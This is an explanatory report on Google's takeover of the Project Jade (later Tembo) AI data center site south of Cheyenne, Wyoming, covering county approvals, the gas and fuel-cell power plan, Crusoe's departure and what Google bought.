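# Google's purchase of the Project Jade data center site in Wyoming

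## What is Project Jade, and who is involved?

On 5 November 2026 Google announced its first data center in Wyoming. The company's *Investing in Wyoming’s infrastructure, energy and workforce* (Walter, 2026) put the investment at $17 billion. The next day Crusoe, a Denver company that develops data centers for artificial intelligence (AI), announced that Google had acquired its site in the southeast of the state. Both announcements concern the same campus, which began in July 2025. It was called Project Jade under Crusoe and has been called Project Tembo since mid-2026. By the time of these announcements, Crusoe had been out of the project for five months and Google had filed plans with the county in its own name.

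### The site and its two names

The campus is about eight miles south of Cheyenne on US Highway 85, in Laramie County. The city of Laramie is some fifty miles to the west, in another county. The land was a Lazy D Grazing Association ranch for six decades, according to an August 2026 analysis of public records by measuredai, which publishes research on AI infrastructure. It is now the 1,375-acre Switchgrass Industrial Park, with about 716 acres for the data center and 659 acres for the power plant meant to supply it. The power plant's section of the park and the company that owns that section are both called Cheyenne Power Hub.

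In August 2025 Laramie County (2025) still referred to the project by its two backers, Tallgrass and Crusoe, while the press came to call it Project Jade. On 8 July 2026 the county commissioners told residents that Jade was now called Project Tembo, that Crusoe had withdrawn and that the county was dealing with Google. Both names therefore refer to the same campus on the same land, although Google has redrawn the plans for the buildings.

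### The companies

Google will use the computing on the campus and has taken over its development through its wholly owned subsidiary, Jupiter Star Holdings LLC. In the site plan narrative of 30 June 2026, quoted by measuredai, Google states that through this subsidiary it will be "the developer and owner of the project". *Google Revealed As Customer Behind 2.7GW Data Center Campus Near Cheyenne, Wyoming* (Oladimeji, 2026) also identifies Jupiter Star as the company that replaced Crusoe.

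Crusoe, founded in 2018, builds data centers for other companies and rents out computing through its own cloud service. When it announced the Wyoming project, Crusoe (2025) described a 1.2-gigawatt data center in Abilene, Texas, as its flagship. In Wyoming, Crusoe chose the site, obtained government approvals and designed a power supply with Tallgrass, work it calls pre-construction. It left the project in June 2026 but is still working with Google as the developer of a Google campus under construction in Armstrong County, Texas, outside Amarillo.

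Tallgrass is an energy infrastructure company with pipelines across Wyoming, and its backers include the investment firm Blackstone. Tallgrass started the project with Crusoe and stayed on when Crusoe left. Its subsidiary Cheyenne Power Hub, LLC acquired the ranch land in December 2025, including the data center site, and is building the gas turbines beside it. Tallgrass's Rockies Express Pipeline will deliver the gas. Carbon capture has been part of the plan since the first announcement because Tallgrass has a hub in the region for storing carbon dioxide underground.

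Google will get the power through a regulated utility in Cheyenne, Cheyenne Light, Fuel and Power, which trades as Black Hills Energy. The utility is to buy the output of the generators beside the campus and resell it to Google. Its parent, Black Hills Corp. of Rapid City, South Dakota, had 1.37 million gas and electricity customers in eight states in June 2026 (Black Hills Corp., 2026). In October 2026, Black Hills announced supply agreements with Google that run through 2048, according to Enerdata's *Black Hills signs deal with Google to supply 2.7 GW* (2026). Black Hills also plans to build and own new gas-fired capacity for the project, according to Pattanaik's *Black Hills to invest $1.8bn in gas power for Google data centre* (2026).

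Black Hills agreed in August 2025 to merge with NorthWestern Energy, a neighboring utility group. Bloomberg's *Black Hills to Merge With NorthWestern in $3.6 Billion Deal* (2025) linked the deal to the boom in electricity demand from data centers. The merger closed in November 2026, and the combined company has traded as Bright Horizon Energy since 16 November, according to secwatch.observer's *Black Hills–NorthWestern all-stock merger closes* (2026). Almost all of Project Jade's history predates the new name, so nearly all the filings and press reports use the name Black Hills.

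American Electric Power (AEP), one of the largest electric utility groups in the United States, will build and own a fuel cell plant through Cheyenne Fuel Cell, LLC, a subsidiary outside its regulated business. Fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity by a chemical reaction, without burning it. Telecompaper's *Google plans first data centre in Wyoming with carbon capture system* gives the plant's capacity as 702 megawatts. Bloom Energy makes the cells and sells them to AEP. Bloom's shares fell more than 14% on the day of Google's announcement because investors feared new restrictions on data centers, according to Reuters' *Google plans $17 billion Wyoming data center amid rising threats of curbs* (2026).

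Related Digital's role is the least clear. Broadband Breakfast's *Wyoming Joins In on America's AI Infrastructure Boom* (2025) describes it as the data center arm of Related Companies, a real estate developer. Reuters and Telecompaper list it among Google's partners in Wyoming, but neither explains what it does. It also has an unrelated project in the area, a 115-acre campus in the Cheyenne Business Parkway, where it broke ground in October 2025 with the cloud company CoreWeave as the first tenant (Related Digital, 2025).

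### Campuses, megawatts and the trade's vocabulary

A data center is a building full of computers and the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. In an AI data center, most of the computers contain specialized chips that train AI models or run them for users. Racks of these chips draw far more electricity than ordinary servers in the same space. A campus is a group of data center buildings on one site with a shared power supply. Google plans four data center buildings for Tembo, with offices, logistics and network buildings around them and a bank of batteries on the site.

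The industry measures data centers by the power they draw, because floor area is a poor guide to how much computing a building can hold. Power is the rate at which a customer uses electricity, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 MW, enough for about 750,000 American homes at once. Energy is the total used over a period, so a load of 1 GW uses one gigawatt-hour every hour. Crusoe and Tallgrass announced Jade at 1.8 GW. If the campus drew that much for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would use about 15,800 gigawatt-hours. Real use would be lower, at least in the early years, because Google's demand is due to grow in stages between 2027 and 2030.

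The 1.8 GW is a load, meaning the power that the customer draws. Generating capacity, the most that a set of power plants can produce, is usually larger because turbines break down and need maintenance, so backup is needed. Black Hills puts the resource portfolio for Google, meaning all the generating capacity assigned to it, including backup and reserve, at about 2.7 GW. Press reports often confuse load with capacity. MATR's *Google Commits $17 Billion to Wyoming Data Center Expansion* (2026), for example, describes a 702-megawatt data center, but 702 MW is the capacity of the fuel cells alone.

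In the industry, a hyperscaler is a company such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon that runs computing on a very large scale, both for its own products and for cloud customers. A neocloud is a newer, more specialized company that builds data centers or rents out AI computing. Reuters uses the word for Nebius, IREN and Nscale, and measuredai applies it to Crusoe. Hyperscalers are often customers of neoclouds because they have more demand than they can house, and a neocloud may have a site ready sooner. The distinction between the two is loose, and a neocloud can be a landlord in one place and a tenant in another. CoreWeave, for example, is a tenant in Cheyenne.

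Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, described his company's work in Wyoming as "origination, entitlement, and de-risking". Origination is finding a site and bringing the partners together. Entitlement is getting the zoning changes and government approvals that make the land legally ready for construction. De-risking is settling the uncertainties, above all about power and permits, that would put off a buyer or lender. A site where this work is done can be worth much more than bare land, because the new owner does not have to start the applications from scratch.

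### Why electricity decides the location

A data center needs land, fiber-optic connections, cooling and steady power, and power has become the hardest of these to find. Jean (2026) reported in *How Black Hills Energy Is Preparing For Surge* that single projects in Wyoming now call for as much electricity as a small state uses. TechRadar's *Crusoe claimed it “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, compares Jade's load with that of the city of Denver.

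At full size, Jade would draw about four times the highest load that Cheyenne Light, the local utility, has ever served, which was 439 MW in July 2026. Jade is also only one of several projects. Howland (2026), in *Bright Horizon utility lands Microsoft data center deals amid Wyoming buildout*, put the utility's near-term data center pipeline at 3 GW, with a further 2.5 GW in less advanced talks. No utility keeps that much capacity idle, so someone has to build new power plants for these customers, and the customers need a way to connect to them.

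Connecting a new power plant or large customer to the grid can take years. In much of the United States, each waits in an interconnection queue while engineers study how it would affect the network and which lines and substations it would require. A developer can shorten the wait by building a power plant next to the data center to serve only that customer, which is the approach at Cheyenne. The site must be practical for a large power plant, so developers choose it largely for its access to fuel and space for the plant.

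Google has changed how it chooses locations for this reason. Amanda Peterson Corio, its global head of data center energy, said in November 2025 that the company applies an "energy first" screen before deciding where to build, measuredai reports. Google describes a related approach for a data center in Texas, which it calls co-location. The buildings come online together with dedicated clean power, which reduces demand on the local grid. Money is a weaker constraint for a company of this size. Alphabet spent $52.5 billion on capital investment in 2024 and expected to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026. According to measuredai, power, water and land increasingly limit its expansion.

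The Cheyenne site does well on such a test. The Rockies Express Pipeline crosses this corner of Wyoming, the ranch had room for both a power plant and a data center, and Tallgrass could offer gas and a place to store carbon dioxide. Ten data centers already operate around Cheyenne, according to MATR, and the local utility has had a special rate schedule for very large customers since 2016, which it first drew up with a Microsoft data center in mind.

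### Timeline

The dates of county decisions and of the April 2026 agreement come from measuredai, the others mainly from the companies' own announcements.

- **24 July 2025:** Crusoe and Tallgrass announce a 1.8 GW AI data center campus in southeast Wyoming.
- **October 2025:** Laramie County approves the zone change for the site.
- **6 January 2026:** The county commissioners approve the site plans for the data center and the power plant.
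- **22 April 2026:** Black Hills' Wyoming utility signs a generation reservation agreement with the project's customer.
- **9 June 2026:** Crusoe says it has paused development at the customer's request.
- **10 June 2026:** Black Hills says the project continues and that Crusoe is no longer the development partner.
- **8 July 2026:** The county tells residents that Project Jade is now Project Tembo, with Google in charge.
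- **6 October 2026:** Black Hills announces long-term supply agreements with Google.
- **5 November 2026:** Google announces its first Wyoming data center.
- **6 November 2026:** Crusoe announces that Google has acquired the site.

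## How was the site approved?

Most of Crusoe's publicly visible pre-construction work in Wyoming took place between July 2025 and January 2026. In less than six months, Crusoe and Tallgrass turned grazing land into an industrial park with two approved site plans. Laramie County made all the land-use decisions.

### The announcement and the choice of land

On 24 July 2025 Crusoe and Tallgrass announced a 1.8 GW campus that could later grow to 10 GW. Crusoe said natural gas and future renewable energy projects in the region would supply the power, with carbon capture as a long-term option. Tallgrass would contribute its gas and water assets in the state. The companies did not disclose a price, opening date or customer, and gave the location only as "southeast Wyoming". Governor Mark Gordon welcomed the project as good news for the state's gas producers and linked it to his trade missions to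 Taiwan and Japan.

At the county hearing the following January, Tallgrass's project director, Raymon Williams, explained the choice of land. According to Jean (2026), in *Huge Cheyenne Data Center Grows To 2.7 Gigawatts*, he cited the gas supply, a nearby carbon dioxide pipeline, a fiber-optic network, and the railways and interstate highways that make it easier to bring in large equipment. He also praised the local workforce and Wyoming's regulators. The cool climate helps too, because computers need less cooling when the outside air is cold, and Gordon had earlier cited it as one of the state's attractions, according to Inside Climate News' *Wyoming County Approves Construction of What Could Become the Largest Data Center*. But since most of Wyoming is cool, the pipelines better explain why the companies picked this ranch. They also fit Crusoe's usual method of finding cheap, underused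 energy and building next to it.

The ranch also had a single owner, measuredai found, so the developers did not have to combine several properties to create the park.

### The zone change

The developers applied in July 2025, the month of the announcement, to rezone the ranch land as a planned unit development. Under this type of zoning, the county approves one set of rules for a whole tract instead of applying its standard districts. The Planning Commission hears from staff, experts, applicants and residents and then makes a recommendation, according to Laramie County's *Planning Commission Meeting*. The elected Board of County Commissioners then decides whether to approve the request.

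The county's leaders showed their support before the Planning Commission held its hearing on the project. In the last week of August, board chair Gunnar Malm met the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, Senator Cynthia Lummis and representatives of both companies. In its press release on the meeting, Laramie County called the project "forthcoming" and described it as direct support for President Trump's AI Action Plan. Laramie County's *Planning Commission on 2025-09-11 3:30 PM* (2025) lists the hearing for 11 September.

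The board took up the request on 7 October. The item in Laramie County's *Board of County Commissioners on 2025-10-07 3:30 PM* (2025) covers parts of three survey sections, which are squares of about 640 acres each. The commissioners approved the change unanimously, according to a press digest by the news site WyoFile, which created the Switchgrass Industrial Park. Of the park's five lots, Lots 1 to 3 are for the data center and Lots 4 and 5 are for the power plant. This division suited a project in which different companies would build the two halves, and it later allowed Google to take over only one of them.

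Laramie County attached no conditions to the zone change, measuredai reports. Commissioners in Platte County, to the north, were more cautious when they rezoned 5,344 acres of ranchland for another data center in September 2026. *Platte County Commissioners Push Back, Then OK Industrial Zoning For Data Center* (Meadows, 2026) reports that the land there will return to its old zoning if construction does not begin within five years, and that any use of it requires a special permit. But the Platte County developer was still evaluating its site and could not answer many of the commissioners' questions, while Crusoe and Tallgrass came back to Laramie County within three months with detailed plans. Even so, Laramie County gave up its chance to set terms at the zoning stage, which left the site plans as its main remaining check.

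On 25 September, before the board voted, BFC Power LLC applied to the Wyoming Department of Environmental Quality for a separate permit to build up to 900 MW of fuel cells, according to Cleanview's *Project Jade*.

### The hearing of 6 January 2026

The board held one public hearing on two site plans and had to vote on each separately, according to the agenda in Laramie County's *Board of County Commissioners on 2026-01-06 3:30 PM* (2026). One plan was for the Project Jade data center, and the other was for the power plant, under the name BFC Power and Cheyenne Power Hub. The board approved both unanimously.

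Press accounts differ on the details. Power Magazine's *Wyoming Approves Data Center Campus* dates the vote to 5 January, a day too early, and Jean writes of building permits, which come after a site plan. A site plan shows how a developer will arrange buildings, roads and drainage on land that already has the right zoning. Laramie County's *Site Plan*, an application form that predates the county's 2025 land use rules, requires a project description, the deed to the land, and drainage and traffic studies unless the county waives them.

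Crusoe planned five data center buildings of up to 800,000 square feet each, about 4 million square feet in all. New Project Media's *Crusoe, Tallgrass receive Laramie County, WY approvals*, citing county filings, also lists two support buildings, emergency generators and batteries, on about 600 acres. The first of six phases would provide ponds, roads and utility lines for the whole site. The first data center would be built in the second phase and the fifth in the last. Construction was to begin by the end of March 2026 and the first building to open by the end of 2027, although officials quoted by Power Magazine hoped it would open by the middle of that year. The site plan estimated a peak of about 5,000 construction workers, and Crusoe expected about 400 permanent jobs.

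The power plant on the neighboring lots would combine gas turbines with fuel cells. By then its planned capacity had reached 2.7 GW. Tallgrass also marked two areas of its land for future development, but the vote did not cover them. Any expansion toward 10 GW would need further approvals.

Williams put Tallgrass's investment at $7 billion. Jean attributes more than $50 billion to Crusoe alone, but Power Magazine gives that figure for the whole campus. Power Magazine is more likely to be right, since New Project Media reports more than $40 billion for the data center and more than $7 billion for the power plant.

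#### "Bring your own power"

Matt Field, Crusoe's chief real estate officer, described the power supply to the commissioners as "bring your own power". He said the data center aimed to supply all of its own electricity so that it would not affect local rates. That description fits the generators, which the developers planned to build specifically for this campus, but it is wrong about who sells the electricity. Tallgrass's subsidiary told federal regulators in July 2026 that the seller is Black Hills, according to measuredai.

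Crusoe's plans may have changed between January and July, but there were signs of a grid connection at the time of the hearing. Cleanview noticed a substation in the site plans. Black Hills applied that month for a state certificate to build a substation for the project, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Partner Pulling Out Doesn’t Slow Huge 2.7GW Cheyenne Project Jade Data Center* (2026). Drew Perkins, the governor's chief of staff, also told the commissioners that the data center's operator would probably want a connection eventually, in case the site's own power plant failed. Crusoe listed grid power alongside the turbines and fuel cells when it described the power strategy again in November 2026.

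State senator Cale Case, who has followed the issue in the legislature, told Jean that the connection was the most important question for other customers, because if the campus ran short, Black Hills might have to buy expensive power for it and everyone else at the same time. Perkins in effect addressed this concern at the hearing when he said that the state's large-load rates would make Crusoe and Tallgrass pay any extra cost of connecting. Case said he would believe such promises when he saw them kept.

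#### Residents and commissioners

Neighbors criticized the project at the hearing and urged the board to reconsider. But the Hyndman Homesites Homeowners Association, which represents a community next to the site, accepted in a letter before the vote that the project was inevitable. It asked the county to deal with problems including traffic, noise, light, odors, turbine emissions and the location of wastewater ponds. It also asked the state's wildlife agency to enforce the requirements that protect migration routes.

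The most pointed questions were about water. The developers planned to drill through the Ogallala Aquifer, which supplies drinking water, to reach industrial water in deeper rock. Randy Fox, the association's president, asked whether the state had enough data to show that such wells would not damage the aquifer. Thomas White, another resident, asked what would happen if a well leaked and how much water the developers would take. Inside Climate News reported both questions and noted that Wyoming had no law for tracking the environmental and economic effects of AI data centers. Two months earlier, the Wyoming Outdoor Council, a conservation group, had recommended that the state require these centers to report their energy and water use publicly.

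The commissioners saw the project mainly as a new market for Wyoming gas and a contribution to national defense. Malm said the gas would produce power for use in Laramie County instead of leaving the state, and he compared the county's role in AI with its long role in nuclear deterrence. Cheyenne is home to F.E. Warren Air Force Base, which operates nuclear missiles. Perkins made a similar case, telling the board that federal officials had warned Wyoming and other states in November that losing the AI race would mean ceding leadership to China.

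Malm also said that residents' energy bills would not be affected and that water use would be minimal, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Laramie County commission unanimously approves massive AI data center* (2026). He was repeating what the companies had told the board. The assurance about bills was especially hard to test in January because Black Hills did not yet have a supply contract with the customer. The companies had not publicly named the customer.

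The site plan approvals came with conditions. New Project Media reports that before construction could begin, the developers had to answer outstanding comments from public agencies, record easements and obtain the remaining regulatory approvals, and the county had to give a final certification. None of these conditions limits noise, traffic or water use, the issues the neighbors had raised.

### Decisions outside the county's control

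A county in Wyoming decides how people may use land, but it does not license a power plant or set electricity rates. Several of the residents' questions were therefore for other authorities:

- **Air:** The Department of Environmental Quality decides on emissions. It issued the air permit for the turbines on 2 July 2026, almost six months after the hearing and several weeks after Crusoe had left.
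- **Water:** The State Engineer regulates wells. Williams told the commissioners that Tallgrass would meet all of that office's requirements.
- **Electricity:** The Wyoming Public Service Commission oversees Black Hills, including its new substation and the terms on which it serves very large customers.
- **Federal matters:** The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees interstate gas pipelines and wholesale power sales.

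Crusoe's statement that it completed the "governmental approvals" is therefore accurate for the county's land-use decisions but not for the whole project.

Wyoming also reviews very large industrial projects through a process called industrial siting, which examines whether a community can absorb the effects of construction and can take up to 18 months. The Wyoming Legislature's *Exemptions; information required* (2026) exempts "nonmineral processing facilities" in industrial parks that a local government has designated. An exempt developer pays no fees and needs no state certificate, but must still give the state some information about the project.

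It is unclear whether Project Jade used this exemption. Jeff Pope, a lawyer who chairs the economic development group Cheyenne LEADS, told the Platte County commissioners that data centers in Cheyenne had in practice been built on land already zoned for industry. Switchgrass was ranch land until October 2025. If the exemption applies there, the county's zone change also spared the developers a long state review.

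Politicians disagree about whether that is a proper use of the law. *After Attorney General Says Don't, Converse County Won’t Fast-Track Data Centers* (McFarland, 2026) describes a dispute in Converse County, where commissioners designated an industrial park in April 2026 and reversed the decision a month later. State representative Kevin Campbell called the exemption a loophole that removed a safety net for local communities. Commissioner Rick Grant replied that the legislature had created it deliberately and that developers would still have to study traffic, jobs and economic effects. The state attorney general's office objected because Converse County has no zoning. Laramie County has zoning, so that objection would not apply there.

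In June 2026, Google replaced the site plan that the county had approved for Crusoe, but kept the project in the industrial park created by the county's October 2025 vote.

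## Why did Crusoe leave?

None of the companies has publicly explained the change of developer. Crusoe has acknowledged that it stopped work at its customer's request, and Google's filings with Laramie County show that Google was the customer. The only account of Google's motives, which is plausible but unconfirmed, comes from unnamed people who told Bloomberg in June 2026 that Google was worried about the project's cost and timetable.

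### The statements of 9 and 10 June

In a press release on 9 June, Crusoe (2026) said it had contracts for 4.9 GW of AI infrastructure, including data centers it builds for other companies and capacity for its own cloud service. It listed five campuses under contract to hyperscalers, four in Texas (two of them in Abilene) and one in Missouri. The release does not mention Wyoming. *Crusoe Touts 5 Gigawatts of Data Centers, Pauses Wyoming Site* (Bloomberg, 2026) quotes a company statement from the same day: "At the request of our customer, Crusoe has paused its development activities". The article describes the tenant as undisclosed.

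Black Hills Corp. responded the next morning, 45 minutes before the New York stock market opened. It told investors that the project "has not been paused" and that Crusoe was "no longer the development partner". The utility was now working directly with the customer and still expected service to begin in early 2028. It had an obvious interest in correcting the impression of a pause, since its chief executive, Linn Evans, called the project a significant opportunity for the company. It also worded the statement cautiously, describing the customer as "potential" even though that customer had already advanced more than $200 million for generating equipment.

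Tallgrass officials told Cowboy State Daily the same day, on condition of anonymity, that work had not stopped and that they were dealing directly with the client, which was the same company as before. They had learned of Crusoe's statement from Bloomberg's article. In their view, Crusoe's exit would change only the sign on the buildings, but Crusoe had been responsible for more than $40 billion of the planned investment, which another company now had to take on.

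The three statements conflict less than they seem to. Crusoe was describing its own work on the data center, while Black Hills and Tallgrass were describing the whole project, and the power supply was then its most active part. Tallgrass had begun earthwork for the power plant. The data center's builder, DPR Construction, had held a stormwater permit, which contractors need to control runoff from ground they disturb. That permit ended on 8 June, the day before Crusoe's statement, and no new one replaced it, according to measuredai.

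Work on the data center lots does not seem to have resumed quickly. Baxtel's *Google*, a directory of the company's data centers, cites press reports that mass grading would happen in late 2026 at the earliest and building construction in 2027. Tallgrass's claim that work never stopped therefore fits the power plant but probably not the data center. Crusoe's word "paused" was misleading because it suggests that the same company will resume work.

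### Bloomberg's report and Crusoe's reply

On 11 June Bloomberg published a second story, citing people familiar with the matter. It reported that Google "had raised concerns about the costs and timetable under Crusoe's watch", as quoted by measuredai. Bloomberg described Crusoe as "pushed aside" and reported that Google was completing a deal with the remaining partners to buy computing from the site. TechRadar repeated the main points the next day.

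*报道：Google疑虑致Crusoe被迫退出，怀俄明州AI数据中心项目并未终止*, a longer summary of the story by 杨 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, includes Crusoe's reply. A spokesperson said Crusoe had not signed a formal agreement with the prospective customer in Wyoming but had entered exclusive negotiations. The company had done some early site preparation and obtained local approvals, which a subsidiary held. It had now stopped work on the site.

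This reply means that the "customer" in the 9 June statement, the company that had asked Crusoe to pause, had not yet agreed to become one. It also explains why Crusoe left Wyoming out of its 4.9 GW of contracts. Exclusive negotiations usually prevent at least one side from dealing with rivals for a time, but they do not oblige either side to sign. Crusoe had therefore taken a very large project through the county's approval process without a binding commitment from the company that was to use it.

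An unnamed source defended Crusoe in more detail. According to 杨, the source said that Crusoe's departure was not yet final and that the company was still negotiating to keep a role. Crusoe had last been in contact with the prospective customer on Monday, 8 June, and had submitted a budget within the customer's acceptable range. The more likely outcome, however, was that another company would buy Crusoe's interest in the project. TechRadar describes the source as a Crusoe employee, whereas 杨 describes someone familiar with the company's business, but either way the person was giving Crusoe's side of the story. The remark about the budget is the only direct answer to the complaint about cost, and it is a weak one, because Crusoe could have submitted an unacceptable budget earlier in the spring. The source's reported remarks do not address the timetable.

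Bloomberg's sources also said that Crusoe had offered the Wyoming project to Oracle before it approached Google. They said Oracle doubted the plan for supplying power and did not want to work with Crusoe on data centers beyond the first site of Stargate, Oracle's data center program with OpenAI. If they are right, Google was the second large company to have reservations about Crusoe's proposal, but its reservations were different. Google kept most of the power plan that Oracle had doubted and replaced the developer.

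### The expansion in Abilene

A few months earlier, Crusoe had lost an expansion deal at its flagship campus in Abilene, the first Stargate site, when Oracle and OpenAI dropped their plans for more capacity there in early March 2026. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) attributes the decision to long negotiations over financing and to OpenAI's changing needs. Meta then considered leasing the expansion site from Crusoe, and the chipmaker Nvidia helped arrange the talks.

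Fortune (2026) reported on 27 March that Microsoft was taking over the Abilene construction project that OpenAI had declined, which would make the two companies neighbors. By June, Crusoe had broken ground on a 900 MW campus for Microsoft. On the original 1.2 GW campus, two of the eight buildings were operating and the other six were under construction, according to Crusoe.

Abilene is poor evidence that Crusoe could not deliver in Wyoming. Crusoe did not cause OpenAI's needs to change, and a dispute over financing may have had little to do with the quality or speed of construction. Crusoe also found a new customer within about three weeks. Its position in Abilene was different from its position in Wyoming, because in Abilene it controlled the expansion site and could offer it to someone else when a tenant withdrew.

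Google did not depend on Crusoe for land or electricity in Wyoming. Tallgrass's subsidiary had owned the ranch since December 2025. Black Hills had signed its equipment agreement directly with the customer in April, and on 6 August Evans told investors that the utility had insisted on negotiating with the end user "from essentially day 1". He added that Crusoe's exit had not affected those negotiations. AEP has a 20-year agreement to sell Google the output of the fuel cells, measuredai reports. The two sides extended the deadline for meeting that agreement's conditions in June, the month Crusoe left.

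Crusoe's main assets were the local approvals, its designs and its place in the negotiations. This explains how Google could drop Crusoe without finding a new site or power supply, but not why Google wanted a different arrangement.

### When did Crusoe leave?

Local reports differ on the date, and Cowboy State Daily gives two in the same article. The other evidence suggests dates from early May to July.

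| Date | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "Early this year" | Timing of the exit in an account from Tallgrass officials | Cowboy State Daily |
| About mid-April | Timing in the same account, "roughly two months" before 10 June | Cowboy State Daily |
| Early May | Laramie County officials meet Google | measuredai |
| 8 June | DPR's stormwater permit for the data center ends | measuredai |
| 8 June | Crusoe is still in contact with the prospective customer | 杨 |
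| 10 June | Black Hills says Crusoe is no longer the development partner | Black Hills Corp. |
| 8 July | The county tells residents that Crusoe has withdrawn | measuredai |

Crusoe most likely lost its position gradually. Tallgrass and Google seem to have begun working without it in April or May, while Crusoe continued trying to keep a role until at least the second week of June. Black Hills signed an agreement with the customer on April 22, which would fit the April date. But Black Hills says it had always negotiated with the end user, so the agreement does not prove that Crusoe had already left.

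The stormwater permit is also limited evidence, because a contractor can keep a permit open for weeks after its crews leave. DPR's crews may therefore have left before its permit ended. None of the companies has published a document formally ending Crusoe's role. June is the safest date for the exit because a listed company had told its investors by June 10 that Crusoe was out.

### How Google's name came out

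The county named Google in public almost two months before the local press did. On 14 May the planning director told a hearing that "we met with Google last week". The county disclosed in a letter the following week that its only confidentiality agreement was with Crusoe, according to measuredai. No similar agreement required officials to keep Google's name secret. The director's remark attracted little attention, and on 11 June Cowboy State Daily was still writing about an unnamed client. Bloomberg identified Google that day, citing anonymous sources.

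Google confirmed its role in writing on 30 June, when it filed its own site plan with the county as the project's developer and owner. The county's memorandum to residents followed on 8 July. In the next day's *Cowboy State Daily Video Newscast* (Watson, 2026), the reporter Renée Jean said she had suspected Google's involvement for some time and had now verified it from recent filings with the county's planning department. The filings did not give a reason for the change, and on 14 July Oladimeji still described the reason as undisclosed.

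Google was more guarded with the state's utility regulators than with the county. In a 5 August petition to join a case involving Black Hills, it wrote that it "is considering development of data center facilities in Cheyenne". Five weeks earlier it had told the county that it would develop and own the campus. The two filings are compatible, since a company can apply for a site plan before it decides to build, and Google did not yet have a long-term power contract. Google did not announce the project until November.

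The date when Google became the intended customer is less certain. Tallgrass's statement that the client had not changed implies that Google was involved before Crusoe left. Bloomberg's sources said Crusoe was trying to answer a company's concerns in its last weeks on the project, and that company would then be Google.

### Cost, timetable and other explanations

Several claims that Bloomberg attributed to unnamed people later proved correct. Google was the customer, the project continued without Crusoe, and another company eventually bought Crusoe's interest. But the sources expected Google to buy computing from the site, and within three weeks Google had filed plans to own the data center. Either they misunderstood the deal or its terms changed during June. Because they were right on the other points, their report of concerns about cost and timetable is more believable, but no public document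 confirms what Google told Crusoe.

Google's revised plans give some indirect support to the idea that cost was a factor. The company cut the campus from five data center buildings to four, reduced the total floor area from 4 million to about 3.1 million square feet, and halved the estimated peak construction workforce to 2,500, while keeping the planned load at 1.8 GW. A customer that found Crusoe's version too expensive might well make such changes. But Google has long designed its own data centers, and it may have replaced another company's layout with one that suited its equipment.

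Google's later schedule is harder to reconcile with a complaint about time. Crusoe had planned to open its first building by the end of 2027, while Baxtel lists Google's first building for 2028. If the timetable was a serious concern, Google probably doubted that Crusoe would meet its dates, or expected to lose less time by taking over in 2026 than it would to later delays under Crusoe.

Crusoe might also have chosen to leave, but its public statement and the unnamed sources agree that the initiative came from Google. Crusoe said that it had stopped at the customer's request, and the source who defended it to Bloomberg said that it was trying to stay. The county's word "withdrawn" would suit a voluntary exit, and Crusoe had plenty of other work, with a development pipeline of more than 40 GW. Cowboy State Daily also reported that it was seeking more than $10 billion from investors before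 an expected stock market listing.

Crusoe did not leave for lack of demand, since its prospective tenant, Google, wanted the site enough to take it over. By contrast, Carson Kearl, an analyst at the energy data company Enverus, told Cowboy State Daily that most developers like Crusoe with large announced projects had no tenant. He expected as much as 80% to 85% of planned projects to be canceled, mainly because there would not be enough chips and other equipment for them.

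measuredai calls the change one of the clearest cases of a hyperscaler displacing a neocloud from a major campus. That is a fair description of the outcome, but Google did not break with Crusoe altogether, since it is still using the company as developer of its campus in Armstrong County, Texas. Whatever concerns Google had in Wyoming, they did not rule out working with Crusoe elsewhere.

Crusoe gave a more favorable account on 6 November, when it announced the sale of the site and said the transaction "marks the completion" of its pre-development work. Crusoe did do much of that work, and Google kept the site and most of the power plan. But in January Crusoe had applied to Laramie County to build the data center itself, and in June it had described its work as paused. It mentioned neither the pause nor the customer's request in the November announcement. By then it had more than 6 GW under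 contract, up from 4.9 GW in June, so losing the Wyoming project had not stopped it from winning other business.

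## What did Google buy?

In November 2026 Google bought Crusoe's interest in the data center half of the campus. It did not buy the power plant, and it may not have bought any land from Crusoe, because a Tallgrass subsidiary had owned the former ranch since December 2025. The companies have not published the terms of the sale.

### The announcement of 6 November

Crusoe covered the sale in one sentence of its press release, "Crusoe Announces Wyoming Data Center Campus Update", saying that its site in southeast Wyoming "has been acquired by Google". The rest of the release is mostly about Crusoe's earlier work. Crusoe said it had worked with Tallgrass to develop the data center and its power supply in parallel, which required coordinating the energy systems, building engineering, site work and talks with a hyperscaler at the same time. It also took credit for the campus's "hybrid power strategy".

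Crusoe gave no price, acreage, closing date or list of what it had sold. *Google acquires Wyoming data center site from AI infrastructure firm Crusoe* (2026), a Reuters report carried in Dunya News, confirms that the companies did not disclose financial terms. *Google купила у Crusoe площадку Project Jade для ИИ ЦОД* (Авдеев, 2026), a Russian trade report published five days after the announcement, also gave no price. The price may never appear in the accounts of Google's parent, Alphabet, because a purchase would have to be very large to stand out in its capital spending. Crusoe is private, but in June it was expected to list its shares, and a prospectus might show what it received.

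The sale came late in the handover. Google had presented itself to Laramie County as the project's owner on 30 June, and its power contract with Black Hills took effect in September, according to Baxtel. Google may have wanted a firm power supply before it paid Crusoe, or the sale may have closed some time before Crusoe announced it.

### Who owned the land?

The Lazy D Grazing Association transferred the ranch to Tallgrass's subsidiary on 4 December 2025 by warranty deed, in which the seller guarantees its title. The transfer covered the whole industrial park, including the data center's Lots 1 to 3, and several sections around it. When Crusoe asked the county to approve its site plan a month later, it was proposing to build on its partner's land. On 24 July 2026 Tallgrass bought another full section of about 640 acres southeast of the park, and part of a second section.

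In August the data center lots still belonged to Tallgrass, although Google's June site plan had named its subsidiary as the project's owner. A company can own buildings on land it rents. AEP has this arrangement next door, where it leases 86.8 acres from Cheyenne Power Hub and will own the fuel cells on them.

In November, Crusoe called the tract "its" site, though it had not owned the land three months earlier. Either "site" meant something less than the land itself, or the ownership changed in the autumn, or both. Neither Dunya News nor Авдеев mentions a deed.

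Crusoe may have held a contractual right to the land, such as a lease or an option to buy. A developer would be unlikely to design five very large buildings and take them through a public hearing without some assurance that it could use the land. Google could have taken over that right without the land changing owners. Авдеев, a journalist, calls the deal a переуступка, which usually means an assignment of rights and would fit this explanation, but the term does not come from Crusoe.

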